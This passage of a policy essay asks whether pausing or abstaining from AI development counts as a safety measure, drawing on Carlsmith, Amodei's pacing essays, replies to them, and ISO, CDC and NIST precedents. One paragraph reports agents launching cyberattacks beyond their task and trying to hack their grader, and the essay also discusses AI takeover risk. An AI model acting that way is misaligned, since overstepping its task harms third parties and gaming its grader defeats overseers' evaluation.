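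Another objection is that the wide definition is empty because it covers everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the same objection to their own definition of the field, which also depends on the aim of reducing harm. They reply that much ethical work on AI has other aims. For instance, some people may want an AI system to explain its decisions because people are entitled to an explanation, whether or not it prevents harm, and others work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. The wide definition similarly excludes actions with other aims, such as a company stopping development only because it has run out of money.

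Part of the original objection still holds. Under the wide definition, a rule that said "use the most effective safety measure available" would come close to forbidding everything. The rule would need a word like "reasonable", or a requirement that the measure leave the product usable. Under the narrow definition, rules need such qualifications less often, but they sometimes still need one, for example to exclude a filter that blocks everything.

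### Who has the authority to decide

One argument for this view is that deciding whether to build a technology involves benefits, rights and politics, and safety experts have no special authority over any of them. An engineer may know how often a filter fails, but that doesn't tell her how much a new medicine is worth, whether a government may forbid a company to train a model, or who should bear the risk if the company goes ahead. If safety experts call a decision not to build a safety measure, people may mistake a political opinion for a technical finding.

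Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* finds a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gives a company the right to train a large model on data it gathered without breaching copyright or any contract. A moratorium would therefore face an immediate challenge in court. Specialists in testing models are not especially qualified to say how the judges should rule.

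None of this rules out abstention as a safety measure, because listing the options is different from choosing one. A surgeon can tell a patient that not operating is an option, and that it carries the lowest risk of infection, without making the decision for him. She would serve him worse if she left that option out because the decision was his.

Ordinary safeguards involve similar judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer could be sure its model could not assist bioterrorists only by making it refuse to help with any bioengineering, which would deprive many honest researchers of a useful tool. Monitoring users raises privacy questions. Even a safety case depends on a threshold, such as a chance of catastrophe below 0.1 percent. An engineer may be able to estimate whether a system meets that threshold, but not whether the threshold is acceptable to the people who would suffer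 the catastrophe. If the need for such judgements disqualified abstention as a safety measure, it would also disqualify filters, monitoring and safety cases.

Deciding that a whole technology should not exist affects far more people than setting a filter, so those who make that decision need a broader mandate. The argument about who has the authority to decide is a good reason for safety teams to say where their evidence ends, and for companies not to leave the final decision to those teams. It is a weaker reason for changing what the word "safety" means.

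### A separate word for abstention

People who disagree about a pause may still want to work together on testing models or protecting model weights. A separate word for not building a technology would let an engineer join that work without seeming to endorse a pause.

Defining "AI safety" to exclude pausing might keep the support of people like Leicht, who works on international AI policy. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), he thinks that even people concerned only with catastrophic risks should oppose a pause. He prefers to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and use the auditors' findings to design narrower regulation. He reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.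 Leicht expects other lawmakers to condemn the idea of a pause just to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology. If "AI safety" included pausing, proposals for testing and audits might lose support by association.

His examples concern politicians, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers. Leaving abstention out has also not always protected safety work from attack. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts hearing from people in AI safety that a call for a pause would probably alienate supporters. The post then discusses SB 1047, which required much less than a pause. The bill covered only very large or costly models, and one of its main provisions clarified what reasonable care meant for them. Ng still warned that it would stifle the people who build AI models. He also believes that the 2023 summit on AI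 safety at Bletchley Park slowed European development without making anyone safer, although the summit did not adopt a pause. Critics who see safety work as a brake on progress may continue to see it that way whether or not its supporters count abstention as a safety measure.

Defining safety narrowly can also make it too easy for companies to call harmful products safe. Deepak P. worries that the common idea of safety, that nothing visibly unexpected or undesirable happens, gives harmful AI a "veneer of safety". One of his examples is racist software for predicting crime. A police force could test such software thoroughly, protect it against hackers and call it safe, without asking whether it should have the software at all.

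Separate terms are useful even without the narrow definition of safety. Doctors distinguish surgery from medication, though they regard both as treatments. Similarly, someone can call the testing "technical safety work" and the pause "abstention", and invite people to join one without the other, while regarding both as ways of preventing harm.

### Problems with the strict version

The strict version of the narrow definition counts only deployment controls, so it excludes kinds of training that safety researchers describe as part of safety. Lin and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among the mechanisms of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "safety fine-tuning" as further training on additional data to make a model safer.

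Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism that recent safety cases for AI rely too heavily on what developers find when a model is ready for release. Aircraft makers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but they can call an aircraft safe partly because of decisions they made throughout its design. A definition that excluded those decisions would leave out much of what makes aircraft safe.

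Ng accepts something similar about aircraft. He writes that an unsafe plane has a high chance of an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot, so the risk comes from its construction as well as its use. He thinks AI is more like a motor. That comparison works best for misuse, where the danger comes from what a person does with a model. If a model might deceive careful users because of how its developer trained it, the aircraft is the better comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their argument applies less strongly to problems other than misuse, and they want developers to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children. *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024), a reply to them, argues that some safety work belongs in the model and some in its surroundings, and that ruling out either entirely does not help.

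Withholding a finished model raises a different problem for the strict version. If refusing to release a model is the tightest limit on its release, the strict version includes it. But the usual reason for the strict version is that safety belongs to applications, and a withheld model may not have any. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng said that a trained system in a company's data centre, which engineers test but no end user can reach, is a technology and not yet an application. On that reasoning, a developer that discovers its new model can help people make biological weapons takes a safety measure if it sells the model with a weak filter, but not if it locks the model away.

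Defenders of the strict version can avoid this result by counting a refusal to release a model as a safety measure. They then accept that a safety measure can leave the public with no product at all, so they need another reason to exclude the decision not to train. The best one available is that a trained model still has to be safeguarded, while an untrained one does not. Somebody must protect the weights and decide which employees may use the model, and Clymer and colleagues would require a safety case before the company used it in its own research. This is a real difference between withholding a model and not training one, but it is an odd basis for the narrow definition, because it reserves the name "safety measure" for the choice that leaves more danger to manage.

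## The view that slowing down is a separate means to safety

Some people who want slower AI development see it as a way to give safety work more time, not as safety work itself. Postponing a training run doesn't immediately make any system safer, but it gives the developer's researchers longer to learn how to make the next one safe. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly reflects this view, since it would postpone superintelligence until proper mitigations exist. People who hold this view accept the narrow definition of safety work but consider slowing down indispensable, so they seem to need a category that neither definition provides.

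### Carlsmith's three factors

The most detailed version comes from a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three "security factors" that decide whether people keep control of advanced AI:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Research on controlling an AI's motivations belongs here.
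- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith's examples include one company's caution, limits on computing power, agreements between developers, laws, and even boycotts.

Carlsmith connects the factors with a simple model in which AI capability lies on a single scale. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a "safety range", which extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the limit of the range lie, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing that limit.

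Suppose, on an invented scale, that a developer's frontier is at 60, its safety range ends at 70 and its next model would be at 80. The developer can do research until the range reaches 80, or leave the model unbuilt. Leaving it unbuilt keeps the range at 70, but it also keeps the frontier at 60, where the developer can manage it.

Carlsmith also compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers need to be able to stand still until they have melted it (restraint). Standing still keeps the explorers from being gassed, though restraint can seem separate from safety because it melts no slime.

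### Restraint by one developer or by many

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) divides restraint by who exercises it. Individual restraint takes two main forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down and spending its advantage on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. In collective restraint, several developers or countries slow down because of an agreement, a law or pressure from one another.

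A single cautious developer can slow down immediately, without anyone's permission, and its restraint does little to concentrate power in other hands. However, it can gain only as much time as its lead over competitors allows. A developer that drops out can publish safety research for the others to use, but those that continue still create the danger it wanted to avoid.

Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out. The wide definition goes by purpose, so whether dropping out counts as a safety measure depends on the reason. A developer that drops out in the hope of easing the pressure on its rivals is trying to reduce harm, so it has taken a safety measure. Another developer might drop out because it refuses to be the one to destroy humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway, which is closer to conscientious objection. That developer may be right to refuse, but it doesn't expect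 anyone to be safer as a result, so its refusal is not clearly a safety measure even under the wide definition.

### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Collective restraint is worth discussing only if rivals could have reason to join it. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other does and a hare if not. People often assume that rivals could have no reason to join because they think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected.

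In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise your rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what you want and what your rival wants.

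These percentages don't determine which game it is, because that also depends on how bad it would be to live under the rival's order. Survival under your own side's leadership counts as 1, survival under the rival's as *v*, a shared outcome as halfway between the two, and extinction as 0. Carlsmith gives no figure for a race in which both rush, so your expected values below assume that each side is equally likely to finish first and that the first system settles the outcome.

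| Your choice and your rival's | Formula | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only your rival rushes | 0.4*v* | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both rush | 0.25 + 0.2*v* | 0.35 | 0.25 |

When *v* is 0.5, a country does better to hold back if its rival does (0.675 against 0.5) and to rush if its rival rushes (0.35 against 0.2). If the rival sees its own position in the same way, the game is a stag hunt, because neither side has a reason to change course once both are slow or both are racing. When *v* is 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better in both cases even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The game switches from one type to the other at *v* = 1/9, so Carlsmith's comparison holds in this version unless a country regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

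The race may also be more dangerous than either system alone. If both countries build superintelligence and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80 percent. With *v* at 0.5, joining the race is then worth 0.15 and staying out is worth 0.2, so it is better to hold back whatever the rival does. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, and warns that real governments may fit none of these games, because a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway and won't want an agreement.

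The 10 percent figure matters most for the definition. It is the *eventual* risk from a superintelligence that somebody builds later, and it can be lower than 50 percent only because people learned something in the meantime. With *v* at 0.5, mutual restraint beats rushing alone only if the eventual risk is below one in three. Two countries that stopped for ten years and learned nothing would face much the same odds at the end, and each would again have a reason to rush. At least in this example, the whole benefit of restraint comes from the safety work it allows time for.

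### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, draws a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He wrote that the dangers now required more than "investing in risk prevention", and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He treats prevention as one activity and pacing as another that serves it. Pacing, he added, means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

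Two developments had persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up the whole field by helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed having outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, setting common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies (which in some forms would need the government's help to be lawful), and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

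The second essay, in November, combines its rejection of a pause with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, sums them up as rules for companies at or near the frontier only:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders whom they license, test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
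3. Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices work as described, much as supervisors do inside banks.
4. A speed limit applies to the use of AI for improving AI.
5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Under the looser version of the narrow definition, the first three are fairly ordinary safety measures, apart from the power to block a training run before it starts. The last two are about speed.

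### How the speed limit and pacing would work

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Under the initial limit, a company that finished such a model on 1 January would have to wait until early March or April before using it to help design its successor. Meanwhile, its capability researchers could go on working with older models.

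Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and according to Parekh, the company's safety and security teams may use the new model during the wait. The rule slows development and, for two weeks after each advance, gives the people working on safety a better assistant than the people working on capabilities have.

The speed limit is also hard to place in a scheme that separates slowing down from safety measures. It restricts how a company uses a finished model, which makes it a deployment control, so even the strict version of the narrow definition can include it. Yet its purpose is to slow the development of the next model. "Slowing down" seems to describe an effect that several quite different measures can have, rather than a kind of measure.

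Under the fifth principle, a regulator would set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one could be trained or used only if the company had improved its safeguards to match. Some companies already make voluntary commitments of this kind. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capability research. Parekh explains that he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer rather than only slowing it down. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could then forbid a training run, which would stop development of that model, whatever Amodei calls the policy.

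The word "pacing" has no settled meaning. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. On that definition, a pause is the slowest form of pacing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) instead distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed and changing it as circumstances require, from a pause, which halts progress and then resumes it from a worse position. But Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so its opponents attack things nobody has proposed and its supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

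Anthropic's own conduct also makes this distinction less clear. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. Most people would call this temporary halt in building a more capable system a pause, as Krym's title does. Amodei's objection must therefore be to a general pause in AI development, not to every temporary halt.

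### The case for pausing first

In its reply, published on 1 December, the AI Futures Project welcomes several of the principles but disagrees about how long safety work will take. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the United States could make the risk very small with a domestic slowdown, whereas the group thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, a domestic slowdown would have to end before the safety work was done, and an international agreement is probably the only way to get enough time. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

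The group also estimated how much time each of Amodei's measures would gain. It generously assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

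Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figures are medians from the group's own forecasting model and have wide uncertainty. The effect is small because research continues while the training run waits. The company starts later but with better methods, so a long delay can postpone the danger only slightly.

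The six weeks may still have been useful. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wanted to use the delay to strengthen security and improve alignment, and said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay also gives the security team six weeks to prepare before there are any new weights to steal. The estimate of two or three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much more safety work gets done before the next model.

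Westover (2026), a colleague of Lifland's, objects to waiting for a model to prove dangerous in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the policy Westover criticises, a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't convince them. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. Thieves might also steal the recipe for a dangerous model before the company has built one. And nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so under commercial pressure the auditors could approve models they ought to block.

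Westover also favors acting now because outsiders find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop later. A company that accepts the disadvantage today shows that it is serious. This fits Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to, so a pause by one side can change what the other expects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same pause would give the rival an opportunity to get ahead.

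Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the premise of the whole programme, which is Amodei's view that the size of the risk depends on choices and that good choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and says Amodei asserts it without argument. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example draws its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from adequate.

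Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants from legislators, including letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm. But the disagreement about how hard the problem is affects what people call safety. Someone who expects safety research to succeed within a year or two will naturally treat it as the actual safety measure and the slowdown as support for it. If they instead expect the research to fail for decades, they will look to the slowdown for most of their protection and may see little point in reserving the word "safety" for the research.

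### What the time is for

Amodei raises an objection that many critics of slowing down share. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he says, the question was always what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive people, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

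If this is right, the value of a slowdown depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. It also depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith wants most of it to go to alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. He describes another plan, favoured by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem later. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade if it relied on biological brains, so a two-year pause might be long enough for his plan but nearly useless for theirs.

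In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from capability research to other uses. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the point at which AI progress begins to run away by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In their example allocation, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, service to customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research, including safety, rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the reallocation in this example therefore slows capability research without adding to safety research.

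Carlsmith also considers the harm that a year of delay would do. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, each year of delay prolongs them. On these assumptions, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith expects a reduction of that size to be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

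Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If a year of research lowers it to 18 percent, the benefit of the delay is several times the downside. But if nobody does any research and the risk stays at 20 percent, the delay has only a downside.

That calculation supports the objection only because it assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive and bring enormous benefits. It also leaves out the extra year of life people would have if a catastrophe came a year later. Calling an unused delay "worthless" is therefore too strong, even though the delay may do more harm than good overall.

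### A third definition or a finer vocabulary

Neither Carlsmith nor Amodei sets out to define a safety measure, so any definition has to be judged by how well it fits what they write. A third definition could be built from their language, in which safety measures make systems safer and restraint is a means to those measures because it gives people time to develop them. The distinction is useful for the same reason that doctors distinguish a tourniquet from the repair of an artery. A tourniquet gives surgeons time to operate, but patients would die if a hospital mistook it for the repair.

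But a tourniquet is still a medical treatment. Restraint differs from alignment research, but so do many safety measures, so that difference isn't enough to exclude it. For example, testing a model for dangerous capabilities, which falls under Carlsmith's second factor, doesn't make the model safer. Like restraint, it helps only through what people do as a result, and nobody proposes excluding it from AI safety for that reason.

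Carlsmith and Amodei's wording also suggests that they use the wide definition of safety, with better labels for its parts. Carlsmith lists restraint as one of three security factors and defines it by what is "necessary for maintaining safety". Amodei describes his pacing framework as an attempt to strengthen Anthropic's commitment to safety. In the second essay, he lists the pace of development, alongside technical methods and safeguards against misuse, among the choices that make up building the technology carefully. "Safety progress" and "risk prevention" name parts of the field, and both writers need those names to explain how one part helps another.

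Taken literally, the third definition misses the safety benefit of a pause during which nobody does safety work. If a developer cancels a training run because it fears the result, then gives its researchers six months off, the cancellation hasn't helped any safety work, so under the third definition it has nothing to do with safety. In Carlsmith's model, though, the developer's frontier has stayed inside its safety range for those six months. Restraint evidently both gives people time and, while it lasts, keeps a dangerous system from existing. The idle pause does only the second, as does the kind of pause in Gan's model that also stops safety research.

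The wide definition counts the cancellation, because the developer acted to prevent harm. The holiday makes its motives less believable, though, because a company that says it needs time for safety and then does nothing with it invites suspicion that it needed the time for something else. Anthropic's staffing changes are better evidence of why it delayed than any announcement. According to Parekh, it moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow.

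A halt intended to be permanent is harder to fit under the third definition, because no later system would benefit from the extra time. Carlsmith's framework does cover it. He uses "costly non-failure" for outcomes in which humanity keeps control of AI but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence, and he would accept such an outcome if necessary. Never building superintelligent agents is one way to reach it. If safety work mattered only because it kept people from losing control, a permanent halt would achieve the same end by itself, so it would be wrong to call the halt merely a means to safety work.

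Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that in practice nobody could keep to that decision. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power would match a leader that had stopped advancing after 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) months. A project with a tenth of the power would need a little over two years, and one with a hundredth about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but the authorities would still have to keep tightening the limits on computing power throughout the ban.

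From the other side, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks it unlikely that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about a technology with such great benefits. If either of them is right, a halt its founders intend to be permanent will probably be a long pause. The wide definition would count it as a safety measure either way. But founders who expected it to last forever would have little reason to pay for alignment research, and if the ban failed after ten years, the developers who rushed to build superintelligence might know little more about controlling it than when the ban began.

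## How safety engineering and regulation of other hazards treat abstention

People managed dangerous machines, chemicals and organisms long before anyone worried about frontier models. The standards and rulings in those fields are a precedent for the wide definition if they count giving something up as a safety measure, and for the narrow one if they cover only things that people continue to make and use.

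### Elimination in workplaces and machines

The best-known ranking of precautions is the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks five kinds of action by how well they generally work. The workplace examples in the table come from the CDC, and the AI counterparts are rough analogies.

| Level | Workplace example | Possible AI counterpart |
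|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical | Doing a task without an AI system |
| Substitution | Printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Using a small specialised model instead of a general one |
| Engineering controls | Barriers and ventilation | Filters that block dangerous requests |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, limited access to machinery | Staff training and rules about who may use a model |
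| Personal protective equipment | Gloves and respirators | Scanners that check a person's own email for phishing |

Elimination ranks first because, once the hazard is gone, "no exposure can occur". A respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly every time. CDC adds that elimination and substitution can be very hard to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage. The strict version of the narrow definition, which counts only controls on a finished system, would therefore exclude many of the measures ranked highest in workplace safety.

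The administrative controls include adjusting line speeds, so a factory that slows its assembly line to protect its workers has taken a recognised safety measure, though one that ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. The parallel with pacing is loose, because pacing slows a product's development rather than its manufacture, but it shows that a change of speed can in principle count as a safety measure.

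But in all of CDC's examples of elimination, the firm stays in business and just stops using a toxic chemical, a heavy object or a sharp tool. Closing the firm would also end the exposure, but CDC doesn't list that as an example.

Machine designers work in a similar order under ISO 12100, an international standard that Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces in full. A designer first sets the limits of the machine, including its intended use and the misuse one can reasonably foresee. She then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and reduces it in three steps:

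1. *Inherently safe design:* she changes the machine itself, for instance by narrowing a gap until no part of the body fits into it.
2. *Safeguarding:* she adds guards and protective devices against hazards that she cannot practicably remove.
3. *Information for use:* she warns users about the risks that remain.

Only the first step can eliminate hazards. The standard calls this step the most important because a machine's built-in characteristics are likely to keep protecting people, whereas even good guards can fail or be defeated, and users may ignore instructions.

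ISO 12100 partly supports each definition. It defines a protective measure as a "measure intended to achieve risk reduction", which depends on purpose, as the wide definition does. But all its examples apply to a machine or to the people working with one, and it ties the safety of machinery to a machine's ability to perform its intended function. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), extends the standard to machines that use AI and replaces "protective measure" with "risk reduction measure", meaning an "action or means to eliminate hazards or reduce risks". On its own, that phrase would cover a decision not to build the machine, but the draft keeps the link to function and is not in force. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, the draft failed a vote in October 2025, and a third draft went out for public comment in August 2026.

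The flowchart in the 2010 standard shows how abstention fits in more clearly than the definitions do. The process ends when the designer has reduced the risk adequately. Until then, she tries further measures or redefines the machine's limits, and no arrow leads to abandoning the machine. If she can never reduce the risk enough, she never completes a design that meets the standard. Abstention then results from the failure of the three steps, much as a developer that cannot make a convincing safety case does not deploy.

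### What you don't have, can't leak

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz coined the most quoted slogan for elimination, "What you don't have, can't leak". He was arguing about how to build chemical plants, though the slogan sounds like an argument for abstention.

In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz explains that engineers usually identified the hazards of a design and then added equipment to control them. He wanted them to avoid the hazards by changing the design. They could use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or remove unnecessary equipment and operations. For example, an engineer might protect a structure from fire with water sprays, but these have to be turned on. Fire insulation doesn't, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. An engineer who replaces the flammable material with one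 that cannot burn does not have to rely on either.

Two disasters illustrated his argument. In 1974 a leak at Flixborough in England caused one of the worst vapour cloud explosions on record. The plant held a large quantity of hot, flammable liquid under pressure because only a little of it reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated. Ten years later, methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. The chemical was an intermediate, made in one step and used up in the next, and storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used it as fast as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank.

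The lesson did not require anyone to give up the product in either case. Kletz cited other engineers' estimate that a pipe five centimetres across could in theory carry 20,000 tonnes of material a year, so a plant can have a large output without a large stock. When he published the idea in the 1970s, he wrote that he was not suggesting a ban on plants with large stocks of hazardous material. He thought that alternatives would take time and might prove impossible, and that good design and operation could keep essential stocks under control.

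Some hazards cannot be designed out because they are the reason people want the product. Petrol is useful because it burns, so a refinery can keep less of it on site but can't make petrol that doesn't catch fire. The general capabilities of a frontier model may be more like petrol than the tank at Bhopal, since the knowledge of biology that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. Kletz's principle applies directly when a developer can remove the dangerous part and keep the rest, as with some data filtering. Otherwise, only giving up the capability removes the hazard, and the developer can no longer use the principle to decide what to do.

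The same difficulty affects attempts to apply the principle to AI. Feakins and colleagues call eliminating hazards the "first line of defence", followed by reducing risk where elimination is impossible. They warn that elimination may often be impossible because frontier development is so complex. In their example, a model learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether to do so.

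A developer could eliminate this hazard by not training the model, an option the example omits. Feakins and colleagues put elimination first, but they discuss the hazards of a model that somebody is going to build. Their paper is good evidence that safety work should start before deployment, but much weaker evidence that safety work includes abstention.

Engineers commonly assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite. If an engineer multiplies the two, the risk is infinite whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion, so a safeguard lowers the risk only if it brings the probability to zero. If abstention did so, it would rank above any option that left some chance of extinction, however large the benefits forgone.

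They avoid this result with a rule from British safety law that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule lets a company stop adding precautions when the further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This makes the value of the activity relevant again. The rule can still favour abandoning a model, but somebody has to compare what people would lose with how much danger they would avoid.

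### Avoiding a risk

General risk management, unlike machine design, has a name for abstention. ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risks of any kind, calls it risk avoidance. ISO's 2009 vocabulary, reproduced in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, includes "avoiding the risk by deciding not to start or continue with the activity" as a way to treat a risk. ISO kept this option when it revised ISO 31000 in 2018.

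The same list contains "removing the risk source" as a separate item. A factory that replaces a toxic solvent removes the source of a risk and keeps manufacturing, while one that drops the product line avoids the risk by ending the activity. Elimination in the hierarchy of controls mostly corresponds to removing the source, so someone who cites the hierarchy in support of a pause should usually cite avoidance instead.

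ISO 31000 is also a good precedent for the wide definition, although its definition of risk covers more than safety. The 2009 text notes that treatments of harmful risks, which include avoidance, are sometimes called "risk mitigation" or "risk prevention". ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", which can be a policy as well as a device and may not have the intended effect. However, the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whatever they are. A bank that declines a doubtful loan avoids a risk in this sense, but nobody would call that a safety measure. ISO 31000 therefore shows that abstention is an ordinary way to manage risk, but abstention is a safety measure only if it also aims to protect people, as the wide definition requires.

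The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a conditional stop to development as well as release. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe ...".

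NIST returns to the decision at several stages:

- *Before design:* once an organisation understands the setting and likely effects of a system, it makes a "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).
- *After measurement:* if the desirable qualities of a system conflict, the options include removing it from design, development, production or use.
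- *When responding to risks:* the organisation determines whether "development or deployment should proceed". NIST's *Manage*, part of an online companion to the framework, adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and it lists avoiding a risk alongside mitigating, transferring or accepting it.

NIST also advises organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. A hospital that keeps a paper checklist because a proposed AI system would be too risky has followed this advice, and it gives up only that system.

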